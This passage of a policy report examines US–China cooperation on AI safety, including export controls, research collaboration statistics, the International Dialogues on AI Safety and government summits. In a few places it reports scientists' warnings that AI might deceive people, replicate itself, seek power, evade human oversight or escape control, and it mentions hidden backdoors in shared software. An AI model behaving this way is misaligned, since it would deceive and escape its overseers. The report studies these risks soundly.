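| Let BAAI staff run experiments on the university's computers | Uncertain, and depends on the hardware and what they can see or copy |
| Invite BAAI staff to work at the university | Uncertain, because of visas and access to equipment |
| Submit the paper to NeurIPS | Allowed under the corrected policy if no author is, or is affiliated with, a Specially Designated National |

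Under BIS's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*, the export rules do not cover the results of fundamental research if the researchers intend to publish them. The rules still cover controlled technology supplied for the research, so an AI company that lent the university a confidential model would complicate the project, and more so if it demanded a veto over publication. The 2018 edition of the Code of Federal Regulations expressly allows people to share material with foreign co-authors and reviewers if they intend to publish it.

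Export rules also cover taking controlled equipment abroad, or controlled data or software on a laptop, according to *FAQs for Program and Event Screening* (2025), a Harvard guide. The professor could fly to Beijing to discuss the draft, but should not bring any unpublished controlled code.

The university would also have to vet the project. Berkeley Lab's *Export Control Considerations for Entities on BIS Entity List*, a checklist for such reviews, covers whether the work is fundamental research, whether goods or technology will reach the listed organisation, and which items need a licence under that organisation's entry. Some entries require licences for only certain items, according to BIS's *Entity List FAQs* (2025), but BAAI's applies to everything under the export rules. The university would also need to keep Pentagon money out of the project if the institute were on the Section 1286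 list.

On the Chinese side, BAAI could use invented test questions fairly easily, but it would have to notify identifiable users and get their consent before sending their conversations abroad. It would also have to check whether its unpublished methods fell under Chinese technology-export rules, and its staff might need permission to travel. Reporting a serious weakness in a Chinese model would be the least certain step, because the counter-espionage law does not specify when such a finding becomes data related to national security.

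The two sides could therefore legally do a useful version of this project by email, using published models and code. Governments would learn most from a version that used unreleased models and secret tests of dangerous abilities, but the two sides could not easily do that.

### The security case and the reply

Governments have real reasons to restrict even research that aims at safety. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, identify four risks:

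- Safety research can make AI more capable everywhere. Training models on human feedback, for example, made them better behaved but also more useful.
- It can help a rival catch up, if the rival learns more from the project than its partner does.
- It can expose other secrets. Researchers who estimate how much damage an AI could do to a country's power grid need to know where the grid is weak.
- It can give a hostile partner a chance to do harm, such as by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

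Bucknall and colleagues then apply these risks to four kinds of work and judge two of them easier for rivals to share. The first is research on verification, meaning ways to check a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power someone used to train it. Both sides already know the claim, so checking it need not reveal much that is new or make any model more capable. But inspectors in a data centre might learn about its security, and a partner who helped design the checks might hide a way to cheat them. Developing the tools in public, with rewards for anyone who finds a flaw, would reduce the second danger.

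The other is writing protocols, such as common safety frameworks for companies or a shared definition of an AI incident. Such protocols mostly put existing knowledge into an agreed form. The main risk is that a government or company steers the standard to its own advantage.

The paper rates shared infrastructure and joint evaluations as harder. Computers and software that help with safety research can usually help with other AI research too. To evaluate a dangerous ability properly, testers try to get the best possible performance out of a model, and the techniques they use, such as telling it to "think step by step", can also improve the model in ordinary use. The risk depends heavily on what is being tested. Tests for false or biased content carry little risk, while tests of hacking ability may require secret information. The hypothetical project on deception falls in the harder category,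 but probably towards its safer end.

All 22 authors worked at Western institutions, so the paper is better evidence of what Western governments might accept than of what the Chinese government would. Its ratings also rest on argument and examples, not on measurements of how often cooperation has led to leaks. Such cooperation does have a precedent from the early 1960s, when the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic design of devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. It did so because both countries would be safer if both had the devices, and the design revealed little about the weapons themselves.

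Singer (2024) took a similar view in *How the UK Should Engage China at AI's Frontier*. He warned Britain to check whether any technical exchange on safety might improve China's AI, but thought that emergency preparedness, safety assurance and research on verification were unlikely to do so. Singer also co-wrote the 2025 paper, so the two papers are not independent.

The safest topics may also be the least informative, which weakens this reply. Two governments that write down what both already know will not learn whether a new model can help make a biological weapon. Verification is the most promising exception, because neither side has good methods yet and both would need to trust those methods before relying on an agreement.

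Existing rules, however, hardly distinguish between topics. Because BAAI is on the Entity List, exporters need the same licence to send it confidential software that detects deception as they do for confidential software that makes models more powerful, although anyone may publish either openly. Officials could answer that they listed the institute for its military work and cannot control how it uses a tool once it has one. That is a fair reason to refuse it chips, but a much weaker reason to discourage work on a public benchmark, which many universities will hesitate to approve even though the law allows it.

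### Measured effects on collaboration

Researchers have measured the effect of American pressure on science in general, but not on AI safety in particular. *The Impact of US–China Tensions on US Science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) covers more than 113,000 scientists in the United States. After the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, began investigating foreign ties in 2018, scientists who had worked with colleagues in China became less productive than those who had worked with people in other countries. The gap was larger when the measure of productivity included the impact of publications. Because both groups had worked with people abroad, a general decline in international research is unlikely to explain the gap. However, the study concerns the life sciences, where AI specialists are rare.

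Flynn, Glennon and colleagues (2024) found in *Building a Wall Around Science* that between 2016 and 2019 ethnically Chinese graduate students became 16% less likely to attend an American doctoral programme, and those who did attend became 4% less likely to stay afterwards. Scientists in China also cited American work less, while Americans cited Chinese work about as much as before. The decline reflects rising tension and earlier measures, not the 2020 proclamation, which came after the period studied.

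In *Caught in the Crossfire*, Xie, Lin and colleagues (2023) surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities, mostly in the last months of the China Initiative. Of those surveyed, 42% were afraid to conduct research and 61% had thought about leaving the country. People with strong feelings were probably more likely to answer, so the true shares may be lower. These figures also don't show how many scientists left or stopped doing research.

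Bucknall and colleagues, however, found that on AI safety papers, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the largest source of foreign co-authors for American researchers and stayed first through 2022, the last year with complete data. That period includes the China Initiative and the first years of the visa ban. Co-authorship might still have grown faster without these rules, and most American safety papers had no foreign co-author.

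This count also seriously qualifies Ding's finding. A year before his report, Chinese researchers were the most frequent foreign partners of Americans who published on AI safety. His three counts left out the ordinary papers in which much of the contact took place. The amount of contact counted depends on how broadly researchers define safety, since a paper on making image classifiers reliable may have little to do with loss of control.

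There is less evidence about the effects of Chinese rules. *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026), a Globe and Mail report, cites the human-rights group Safeguard Defenders as saying that exit bans rose tenfold over five years, with about 136,000 court verdicts imposing them in 2025. Those verdicts cover legal cases of all kinds, and the figures don't show how many involved AI researchers. The resignations from NeurIPS and the reported approvals for DeepSeek staff are anecdotes that show individual researchers have met these barriers, but not how many joint safety projects the barriers have prevented.

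## Contact between researchers, 2023–2026

Visa rules, sanctions and travel approvals have not kept Chinese researchers out of international work on AI safety. Since 2023 they have appeared regularly on the kinds of lists that Ding counted, sometimes roughly in proportion to China's share of the field, so the academic part of his finding no longer holds as he stated it in 2018. But several of the new lists may overstate ordinary contact, which Asilomar understated, because they come from projects designed to bring countries together.

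### Signatures and contributor lists

The closest successor to the 2015 weapons letter is the pause letter of March 2023, because the Future of Life Institute organised both. Its signatories called for a six-month pause on developing models larger than OpenAI's GPT-4. Ding had found no mainland researchers among the signatories of the weapons letter, but at least two senior scientists from the mainland signed this one. One was Zeng Yi, who also signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk that May, as MIRI records. The other was Huang Tiejun, a Peking University professor and chairman of BAAI, according to the essay *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*

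Two names alone do not establish the Chinese share of signatories. Repeating Ding's count would require identifying the AI researchers among each letter's signatories, confirming where each one worked, and comparing the Chinese share with China's share of AI researchers in 2023. The letters' subjects also matter, because a pause would have mainly restricted American companies, so a Chinese scientist could sign the letter calling for a pause more comfortably than the one on weapons.

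Contributor lists are easier to count. In May 2026, Singapore's government held its second International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety. The participants' research agenda, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, came out two months later. The table applies Ding's 13.1% baseline to its contributor list and two others.

| List | Total | From China | Expected at 13.1% | Who convened or nominated |
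|---|---|---|---|---|
| First International Dialogue on AI Safety, signatories, 2023 | 19 | at least 3 | 2 or 3 | Two Western and two Chinese scientists |
| Singapore Consensus, steering committee, 2026 | 14 | 5 | about 2 | Singapore's government |
| Singapore Consensus, other contributors, 2026 | 94 | 14 | about 12 | Singapore's government |
| International AI Safety Report, advisory panel, 2026 | 32 | 1 | – | Governments and international bodies, one seat each |

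The 94 contributors to the Singapore Consensus are the best comparison with Ding's lists, because the group is fairly large and nobody fixed its national shares in advance. Of the 14 from Chinese institutions, five worked at companies, four at Shanghai AI Lab, three at universities and two at CAICT, the government think tank. The 20.5% baseline for academics would predict about 19 contributors from Chinese institutions, and chance alone would produce 14 or fewer about 11% of the time. That baseline is old, and China's share of AI researchers has probably grown since. At least 20 contributors worked in Singapore, the host country, and excluding them raises China's share from 15% to 19%.

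These figures are much higher than the one guest in more than 150 at Asilomar, but they depend on the host. Singapore belongs to neither side, and its government had good reason to invite people from China because it wanted a global consensus on AI research, which the Asilomar organisers were not seeking.

Governments at the 2023 Bletchley summit commissioned the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), 29 nations, the United Nations, the OECD and the European Union each nominated one member of its advisory panel. China could therefore have had at most one seat, so the panel's membership is little evidence of how interested Chinese researchers are. The panel gave only technical feedback, as Bengio (2026) notes, and more than 100 independent experts contributed to the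 report. Writing the report involves more contact than commenting on it, and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI was already on the first edition's writing team in May 2024, according to Carnegie Council.

### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Four scientists started the International Dialogues on AI Safety in October 2023: Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, both of Tsinghua University. Bengio and Yao have each won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. FAR.AI, a non-profit that does safety research, organised the first meeting jointly with Russell's centre at Berkeley and the Ditchley Foundation in England (FAR.AI, *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety*, 2023). The Safe AI Forum, which began as a project under FAR.AI, now runs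 the series. The organisers are Western, although two of the four founders work in China.

| Dialogue | Main requests in the statement |
|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, near Oxford, October 2023 | Coordinated global action on safety research and governance |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Red lines against autonomous replication, power seeking, help with weapons development, cyberattacks and deception |
| Venice, September 2024 | Coordination of national oversight, safety frameworks for developers, and global funding for safety research |
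| Shanghai, July 2025 | International cooperation on misaligned AI, meaning systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend |
| London, April 2026 | Joint efforts to prevent AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse |

*The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, lists 19 names for the first statement, including Yao, Zhang, Zeng Yi, and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, signed in Beijing and Venice, according to the participant profiles in *International Dialogues on AI Safety*. Two of the five meetings were in China and none were in the United States, so Chinese scientists did not need an American visa to attend.

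The scientists' requests became more specific over time. In Beijing they compared their task to Cold War cooperation against nuclear war, as Silicon UK reported, and listed red lines that AI systems should never cross. In Venice they proposed that governments enforce such limits by requiring developers to show their own national authorities that a system would not cross them. According to IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, an international body could then set common standards, and countries could refuse market access to those who broke them.

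The London statement is more urgent and narrower. In its full text, in Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), the signatories predict that within a year, non-state actors with minimal capacity will gain some of the cyberattack capabilities that only states have had. They want governments and developers to agree on thresholds of hacking ability. A legal compact, rather than voluntary promises, would require any model above the threshold to be tested before release, and might require its makers to delay it. For biology, they recommend removing dangerous knowledge from training data, mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders, and tiered oversight like that for biological laboratories.

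They add that delays matter most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and nobody can recall. Concordia AI notes that Chinese developers release their best models as open weights, so this request would affect China heavily. The Chinese scientists who signed in London were therefore asking companies in their own country to accept delays, which makes their signatures stronger evidence of commitment than signatures on the pause letter.

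The scientists are more cautious about joint work. They say the United States and China have a particular responsibility to coordinate, and they want leading AI countries to share information about threats. But they recommend that each country develop its own capacity to test models for hacking and biological risks, and they do not call for joint testing. The statement presents loss of control, a central worry in Beijing and Shanghai, mainly as a future danger. Terrorists and criminals threaten both governments, so their misuse of AI may be an easier subject to seek agreement on.

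It is hard to establish whether governments acted on any of this. Zhang, a founder of the series, said in *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) that many governments, including China's, had used the statements as a reference for policy, but he gave no example there. One possible case is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which China's cybersecurity standards committee published in September 2024. Concordia AI reports that the framework covers biological misuse, cyber misuse and loss of control, all risks the scientists had raised in Beijing six months earlier. But officials could have learned of these risks elsewhere. Premier Li Qiang had spoken of red lines for AI at Davos in January 2024, two months before the Beijing dialogue, so similar wording in a later document does not show that its drafters took it from the scientists.

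In March 2026 Fynn Heide, head of the Safe AI Forum, took a delegation to Tsinghua University's College of AI for a joint seminar on safety, according to the university's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). Several other unofficial dialogues cover narrower subjects. The Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and a Tsinghua centre compiled parallel glossaries of AI terms, and in April 2024 the Nuclear Threat Initiative started a forum on AI and biology. In its spring 2024 report, Concordia AI counted eight unofficial or semi-official dialogues on AI between China and Western countries since 2022, but only two were mainly about frontier AI safety.

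### What senior Chinese scientists say about the risks

For most of the five years before 2024, outsiders could not tell whether Chinese scientists shared Western worries about extreme risks. By August 2024 the Carnegie Endowment saw "mounting evidence" of such concern in China. That year Yao proposed work on "provably safe AGI". This is close to the goal of Russell's centre, which CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* describes as "provably beneficial systems". In 2025 Yao warned, in a remark that MIRI quotes, that "once large models become sufficiently intelligent, they will deceive people".

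Zeng told the UN Security Council in 2023 that AI poses a risk of human extinction in both the short and the long term, and he later said that a superintelligence might see people the way people see ants. Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, argued in 2025 that the United States and China should rebuild trust to address such risks.

*What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* examines three scientists whom Western media have covered less. Huang Tiejun wrote hopefully in 2015 about a "superbrain" that could surpass the human one, but admitted it was unclear whether people would meet "angels or devils". In 2021 he and six co-authors published one of the earliest substantial Chinese discussions of the dangers of artificial general intelligence. They named three sources of risk: models that people cannot interpret, unreliable algorithms and hardware,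 and "consciousness" that people cannot control. These roughly match categories that Western safety researchers use, but the essay finds parts of the 2021 argument confused. For example, Huang and his co-authors suggest evolutionary algorithms as a feasible way to give a machine human values, but call the same approach extremely difficult in the next paragraph.

Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Lab, proposes an "AI-45° Law", under which safety and capability should improve at the same rate, forming a 45-degree line when plotted against each other. He introduced the idea soon after METR, an American organisation that tests AI models, published a similar graph, and he may have taken it from there. Zhou supports his slogan with resources, since his laboratory does much of China's best work on testing for dangerous capabilities. Huang's record here is weaker, because BAAI has produced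 little safety research.

Zhang Bo, who helped to found AI research at Tsinghua in 1978, worries more about present systems. In 2022 he said that people had expected to lose control of machines only once the machines were nearly as intelligent as humans, but "we have already lost control while machines' intelligence remains so rudimentary". He is also chief scientist of RealAI, which sells AI security products, so he has a commercial reason to stress the danger.

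The three scientists probably did not make most of these remarks to impress foreigners, since they usually spoke in Chinese to domestic audiences and nobody promoted the speeches abroad. Still, Chinese academics cannot freely contradict the Party, and some may talk about safety to gain standing among foreign colleagues. The essay's more telling criticism is that the three scientists' ideas do not seem to have faced much rigorous debate. Low engagement contributes to this problem, and lists of signatures do not reveal it, because two groups of scientists can agree that AI may escape control without having tested each other's proposals for preventing it.

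The scientists do not speak for the Chinese government either. In September 2026, after Anthropic's chief executive proposed a coordinated slowdown, China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering", according to *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026). Western scientists who favour a slowdown likewise do not speak for the US government, since President Trump rejected the idea just as firmly.

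### Papers and co-authors

Concordia AI keeps the most detailed public count of Chinese technical papers on AI safety. It includes papers and preprints on frontier AI, mostly large models or AI for scientific research, to which Chinese authors contributed substantially. It therefore excludes many safety papers about smaller models. It also excludes work on military AI and on protecting AI models from theft.

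| Period | Papers per month |
|---|---|
| 2023, from April | about 7 |
| 2024 | 18 |
| June 2025 | about 36 |
| April 2026 | 57 |

The last two figures come from EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026), which reports Concordia's numbers. Each figure covers a single month, which could be unusual, but the rise is too large for that to explain all of it. At the end of 2024, Concordia thought interest might be levelling off because output had stayed steady through the year. Output then roughly tripled in 16 months. The figures do not show whether China's share of the world's safety research rose, because researchers elsewhere were also publishing more.

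Concordia also counts research groups. A group qualifies if at least one member was among the last two or three authors, where those who guide the work are usually listed, on at least three of the papers. The count rose from 11 in May 2024 to 24 that December. Part of this increase may come from the method. The database covered about 13 months of papers in May and 20 in December, so if the later count used all of them, some groups qualified only because they had more time to publish.

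None of these numbers measures engagement, since a laboratory can publish every month without contacting a foreign one. Concordia cites three papers from 2024 as strong examples of international collaboration, all on the risks of using AI in science. In one, a professor at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and colleagues abroad studied AI agents that carry out scientific work. These examples show that such projects happen, but not how common they are. Bucknall and colleagues found that China supplied more foreign co-authors for American safety papers than any other country, but their count ended in 2022, before most of the growth in Chinese work on frontier models.

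A sound measure would compare safety with the rest of AI. Take all the safety papers from Chinese institutions in a given year and find the share with at least one co-author at a Western institution. Then find the same share for all AI papers from the same Chinese institutions, and divide the first by the second:

R = (safety papers with a Western co-author ÷ all safety papers) ÷ (AI papers with a Western co-author ÷ all AI papers)

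R is the share of Chinese AI safety papers with a Western co-author, divided by the same share for all Chinese AI papers. If R is about 1, Chinese researchers work with Western ones on safety as often as on the rest of AI. If it is well below 1, something about safety discourages contact, such as its sensitivity or a lack of shared interests. At the 2024 rate, Chinese researchers would publish 216 safety papers in a year. If 60 of them had a Western co-author, the share would be 28%, against 35% for AI as a whole, and R would be 0.8. The margin of error on the 28% would be about six percentage points, so one year of data would be just enough to detect a gap of that size.

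Classifying groups as Chinese or Western is harder. Concordia's 11 groups of May 2024 included Microsoft Research Asia, which is part of an American company. They also included a team at ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, whose safety work came from researchers based in the United States. Microsoft Research Asia and the University of Science and Technology of China wrote a paper together on the misuse of AI in chemistry. That paper is either purely Chinese or an example of the contact that Ding found lacking, depending on how one classifies the laboratory. A useful study would publish its results under both classifications and use the same definition of safety throughout.

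### Dependence on a few people

Much of this contact involves the same few scientists. Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin helped found the International Dialogues, and both sit on the steering committee of the Singapore Consensus, along with Xue Lan of Tsinghua. Yao, Xue and Zeng Yi are among the leaders of CnAISDA, China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes. Among the Western scientists, Bengio and Russell also sit on the Singapore committee, and six of its 14 members signed the first dialogue's statement in 2023. Because the new lists overlap, as Ding's counts of grant winners and Asilomar guests did, they are not independent evidence.

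Concordia AI also appears repeatedly in these contacts. Its founder, Brian Tse, is on the Singapore committee, and a member of its staff was one of the three lead writers. Concordia hosted a forum in Shanghai in 2026 with Bengio, Zhou and Xue among the speakers. *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that Concordia staff briefed employees at OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters in October 2026. Concordia is also the source of the main statistics on Chinese safety research. If officials in Beijing or Washington made its work difficult, the West would lose a channel to Chinese researchers and much of its information about them.

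One way to test the objection is to leave out the four best-known names, Yao, Zhang, Zeng and Xue, and count who remains. This removes all three signatories from China already named for the first dialogue, but only three of the 19 Singapore Consensus committee members and contributors from Chinese institutions. The remaining 16 include specialists from Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance and Huawei. The loss is greater among academics, because only six of the 19 hold university posts, counting Yao, and three of those six are Yao, Zhang and Xue. Another five of the 19 are from Shanghai AI Lab, which together with Tsinghua accounts for almost half the total.

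The research behind these meetings is much broader than the meetings themselves. When OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, spread rapidly in early 2026, Tsinghua and Ant Group published a security framework for it, and the Beijing AI Safety Institute released a tool for checking it. Researchers from CAICT, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Nanjing University found a flaw and wrote a patch, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia have also published a framework for managing frontier risks, and AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes it as building on the best practices elsewhere. Most of the key research groups are at universities, but the number at companies rose from two to five during 2024.

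The range of subjects may be narrower than the number of groups suggests. A commenter on *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* searched CSET's map of scientific papers for clusters of safety research in which China had more than a tenth of the output, and found eight. Most of the clusters the commenter listed were about fooling image classifiers and other models with altered inputs, explaining a model's decisions, or training robots and software to avoid unsafe actions. The comment doesn't give the total number of safety clusters, so eight could be a large or small share. But Concordia found a similar pattern in 2024, with most papers on alignment and robustness and far fewer on how models work inside.

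The growth in Chinese research shows that concern about AI safety extends well beyond four famous scientists. It is weaker evidence against the claim that those four account for most of the contact, because most members of the research groups have never signed a joint statement or sat on an international committee. The specialists from Shanghai AI Lab, Fudan University and Zhejiang University who contributed in Singapore are the best sign that contact is spreading beyond the founders' circle.

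## Contact between governments, 2023–2026

Scientists can warn about AI together, but only governments can commit to alerting each other to an accident or testing models jointly as states. Ding had almost no evidence about contact between governments in 2018, when there was little to find. The first global summit on AI safety was held in November 2023, and the United States and China held their first official talks on AI in May 2024. China has attended most of the main meetings since then, but it was absent when Western governments and their partners began to arrange joint tests.

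### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Britain invited China to the summit at Bletchley Park despite objections at home, including from the former prime minister Liz Truss. Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister of science and technology, represented China. On 1 November 2023, China, 27 other countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration. They recognised that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and resolved to identify the risks together, but they did not commit to testing or restricting any model.

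The next day Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, held a smaller session for governments he considered like-minded. Those governments and several leading AI companies agreed that states should help test new models before and after release. Britain had included China in the general discussion but not in the talks about testing, which is some evidence that Western hosts have kept China out of the more demanding forms of contact.

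The invitation still seems to have mattered inside China. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) draws on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese articles and Party documents. It concludes that the presence of prominent Chinese experts at Bletchley and among the signatories of the 2023 statement on extinction risk helped make AI safety a legitimate policy subject in China, though it ranked below economic growth.

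South Korea and Britain hosted the second summit in May 2024. On the first day, the leaders of ten countries and the European Union met online, without China, and agreed to link their safety institutes. China joined the ministers' meeting in Seoul on the second day but did not sign the ministers' statement, for reasons that are unclear. The ministers who signed went further than the Bletchley signatories by agreeing to work on thresholds for severe risk, such as a model's ability to help someone make chemical weapons or to evade human oversight. China may have objected to this commitment, or to joining a process whose main decisions others had made the day before. One Chinese company, Zhipu, did sign the separate company pledges.

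In February 2025 China sent a much more senior representative, Vice-Premier Zhang Guoqing, to the Paris summit. China signed the closing statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, while the United States and Britain refused. The British government said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. A year later China and the United States were among more than 80 countries that endorsed the declaration at India's summit in New Delhi, which was broad and based on voluntary cooperation.

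| Summit | Text | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Declaration on the risks of frontier AI | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Ministers' statement, including work on risk thresholds | Attended, did not sign | Signed |
| Paris, February 2025 | Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | Signed | Did not sign |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Declaration on the benefits and impact of AI | Signed | Signed |

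China and the United States each signed three of the four texts, but the Bletchley text was the only one mainly about safety that both signed. The Paris and New Delhi texts dealt more with development, jobs and access to AI. Because the subject of the summits changed after Seoul, China's later signatures do not by themselves show that it became more engaged on safety.

### China's absence from the network of institutes

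The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. Testers from some of these countries ran the same tests on one of Meta's openly published models to see how much differences in method affected the scores. Such comparisons matter because two governments cannot agree on a danger threshold if their tests give different results for the same model.

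Political ties predicted membership better than having an institute did. Nine of the ten founding members, all except Kenya, had taken part in the leaders' session at the Seoul summit, and Australia joined a year before it announced an institute of its own. China's lack of an institute is therefore a weaker explanation for its absence than it seems, though it is the simplest one. It is also unclear whether China would have accepted an invitation, since it refused to sign in Seoul.

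Even a foreign AI safety institute that wanted contact with China would have had trouble choosing a counterpart. *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, a 2024 survey by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, compared the work of Chinese bodies with the three main functions of the British and American institutes: technical research and testing, standards, and international cooperation. It recommended five counterparts, but none for all three functions.

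| Chinese body | Recommended for | Relevant work |
|---|---|---|
| CAICT | Testing | "Fangsheng", a platform that tests models for bias, violent content and breaches of "public order and morality" |
| Shanghai AI Lab | Research, testing and international cooperation | OpenCompass, a widely used testing platform with some safety benchmarks |
| TC260, a national standards committee | Standards | A voluntary framework for managing AI risks |
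| Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance | International cooperation | A yearly forum for Chinese and foreign experts |
| Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | International cooperation | Safety forums and work on the International Dialogues |

A British official who wanted to compare test methods could go to CAICT or Shanghai AI Lab, but would have to go to TC260 to discuss a common standard. The choice of partner also affected which dangers came up. In an early draft of a technical standard for generative AI, TC260 mentioned "long-term risks" such as deception by AI and the production of biological weapons. The committee left those risks out of its first draft of a more authoritative national standard based on that document. CAICT discussed loss of human control in its own paper on large models. Foreign officials could therefore have reached opposite conclusions about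 whether Chinese officials were losing interest in extreme risks, depending on which of the two bodies they spoke to.

### CnAISDA

China named an official counterpart in February 2025, when the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) launched alongside the Paris summit. Its Chinese name, 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, means roughly "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". The Chinese name puts development first, and "network" is closer than "association" to how the organisation works.

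According to Singer and colleagues, CnAISDA brings together universities, state-backed laboratories and research groups under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Tsinghua University is at its centre and provides its address and telephone number. Its other members include CAICT, Shanghai AI Lab and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. CnAISDA therefore includes four of the five institutions that IAPS recommended, if Tsinghua's institute is counted as part of the university. Canada, France and India have also built their institutes out of existing organisations. CnAISDA is unusual among these newer institutes in focusing on catastrophic risks, the main concern of the first institutes in Britain and the United States.

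CnAISDA's most surprising member is the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID), which had played little part in international AI policy. CCID coordinates more than 20 organisations, including the national semiconductor association, so it may simply provide administrative support. It may also represent industry's interests. CCID also does some work for the military industry, which could make an American agency more reluctant to work with CnAISDA, whatever CCID's role.

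CnAISDA's leaders say it has the government's support, and Singer and colleagues find this credible, but the exact relationship is unclear. This ambiguity is useful to Beijing because officials can hear from experts who worry about catastrophic risks without giving them power over companies or choosing one institution to lead on safety. CnAISDA partly solves the problem of whom foreigners should contact, but a network with an unclear official status may not be able to promise that a ministry will share its test results or that a company will provide a model.

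Singer and colleagues found in June 2025 that CnAISDA mainly represented China abroad and advised the government. It did not appear to be set up to test frontier models itself, although several members tested them under their own names. This division of work seems to have continued, since the security tools and fixes for the AI agent OpenClaw in early 2026 came from separate institutions and a company. Tests in CnAISDA's own name, or rules requiring companies to submit models to it, would be clear evidence of a larger role.

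The study still regards CnAISDA as a victory for Chinese experts who had long warned about extreme risks. It also suggests that the government probably supported it mainly to take part in global discussions, and less out of concern about safety. The motive may matter little for contact with the West at first, because a government that wants to join those discussions has to send representatives. It matters more once foreign partners ask for a major concession, such as access to an unreleased Chinese model.

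### China's proposals for global governance

China had begun to promote its own plan for AI governance before it came to Bletchley. In October 2023 Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, which included risk-based testing and a commitment to keep AI under human control. In it, the Chinese government also opposed exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' development of AI, an obvious criticism of American chip controls. Chinese proposals have linked safety and access to technology ever since.

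China has usually preferred to work through the United Nations, where every country has a seat. In the General Assembly in 2024, it supported an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, and the United States supported a Chinese one on helping poorer countries build AI capacity. Neither resolution was binding, and both left out military uses. Even while they were arguing about chips, the two governments accepted each other's wording on broad aims.

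Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025. China launched it a year later with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy (Roytburg, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, 2026). Asia Times (2026) reports AI partnerships with 28 nations, mostly from the Global South, at the Shanghai conference that month. This is probably the same group, with China left out of the count.

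China presented the organisation to developing countries mainly as a way to share AI and prevent a few American companies from dominating it. Pakistan, a founding member, told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Many countries with little computing power have good reason to worry about being denied technology. But an organisation without the main Western governments adds almost nothing to contact between China and the West, and could reduce it if each side comes to prefer its own forum. Chinese officials can fairly answer that the network of safety institutes started without China.

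### Geneva and the nuclear understanding, 2024

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed at their summit in Woodside, California, in November 2023 to hold government talks on AI. The first meeting took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson* (2024) describes the subject as AI "risk and safety" and lists who took part. The American officials came from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department. The Chinese officials came from the foreign, science and industry ministries, the state planning commission, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's central foreign affairs office.

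Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* says the meeting focused on military uses of AI and was a mismatch between American technical experts and Chinese political and foreign policy officials. It says this caused the discussion to drift into politics and trade. That explanation is less convincing because four of the six Chinese bodies on the White House's list fund, plan or regulate technology. China had sent the right institutions, though perhaps not their technical staff.

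The Chinese delegation may have been less interested in the American agenda than in its own. According to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), it dismissed worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned quickly to export controls. The American side complained about China's misuse of AI. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that Chinese officials "naturally" see American proposals to limit a capability "as being a trap". This is an American view of Chinese motives, but export controls gave Chinese officials a plausible reason to be suspicious.

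China-US Focus (2024) reported that the meeting ended without decisions, deliverables or a joint statement, as observers had expected. But both governments were satisfied with the chance to exchange views. The Americans learned that the Chinese delegation gave little weight to loss of control, although senior Chinese scientists had signed warnings about it in Beijing two months earlier.

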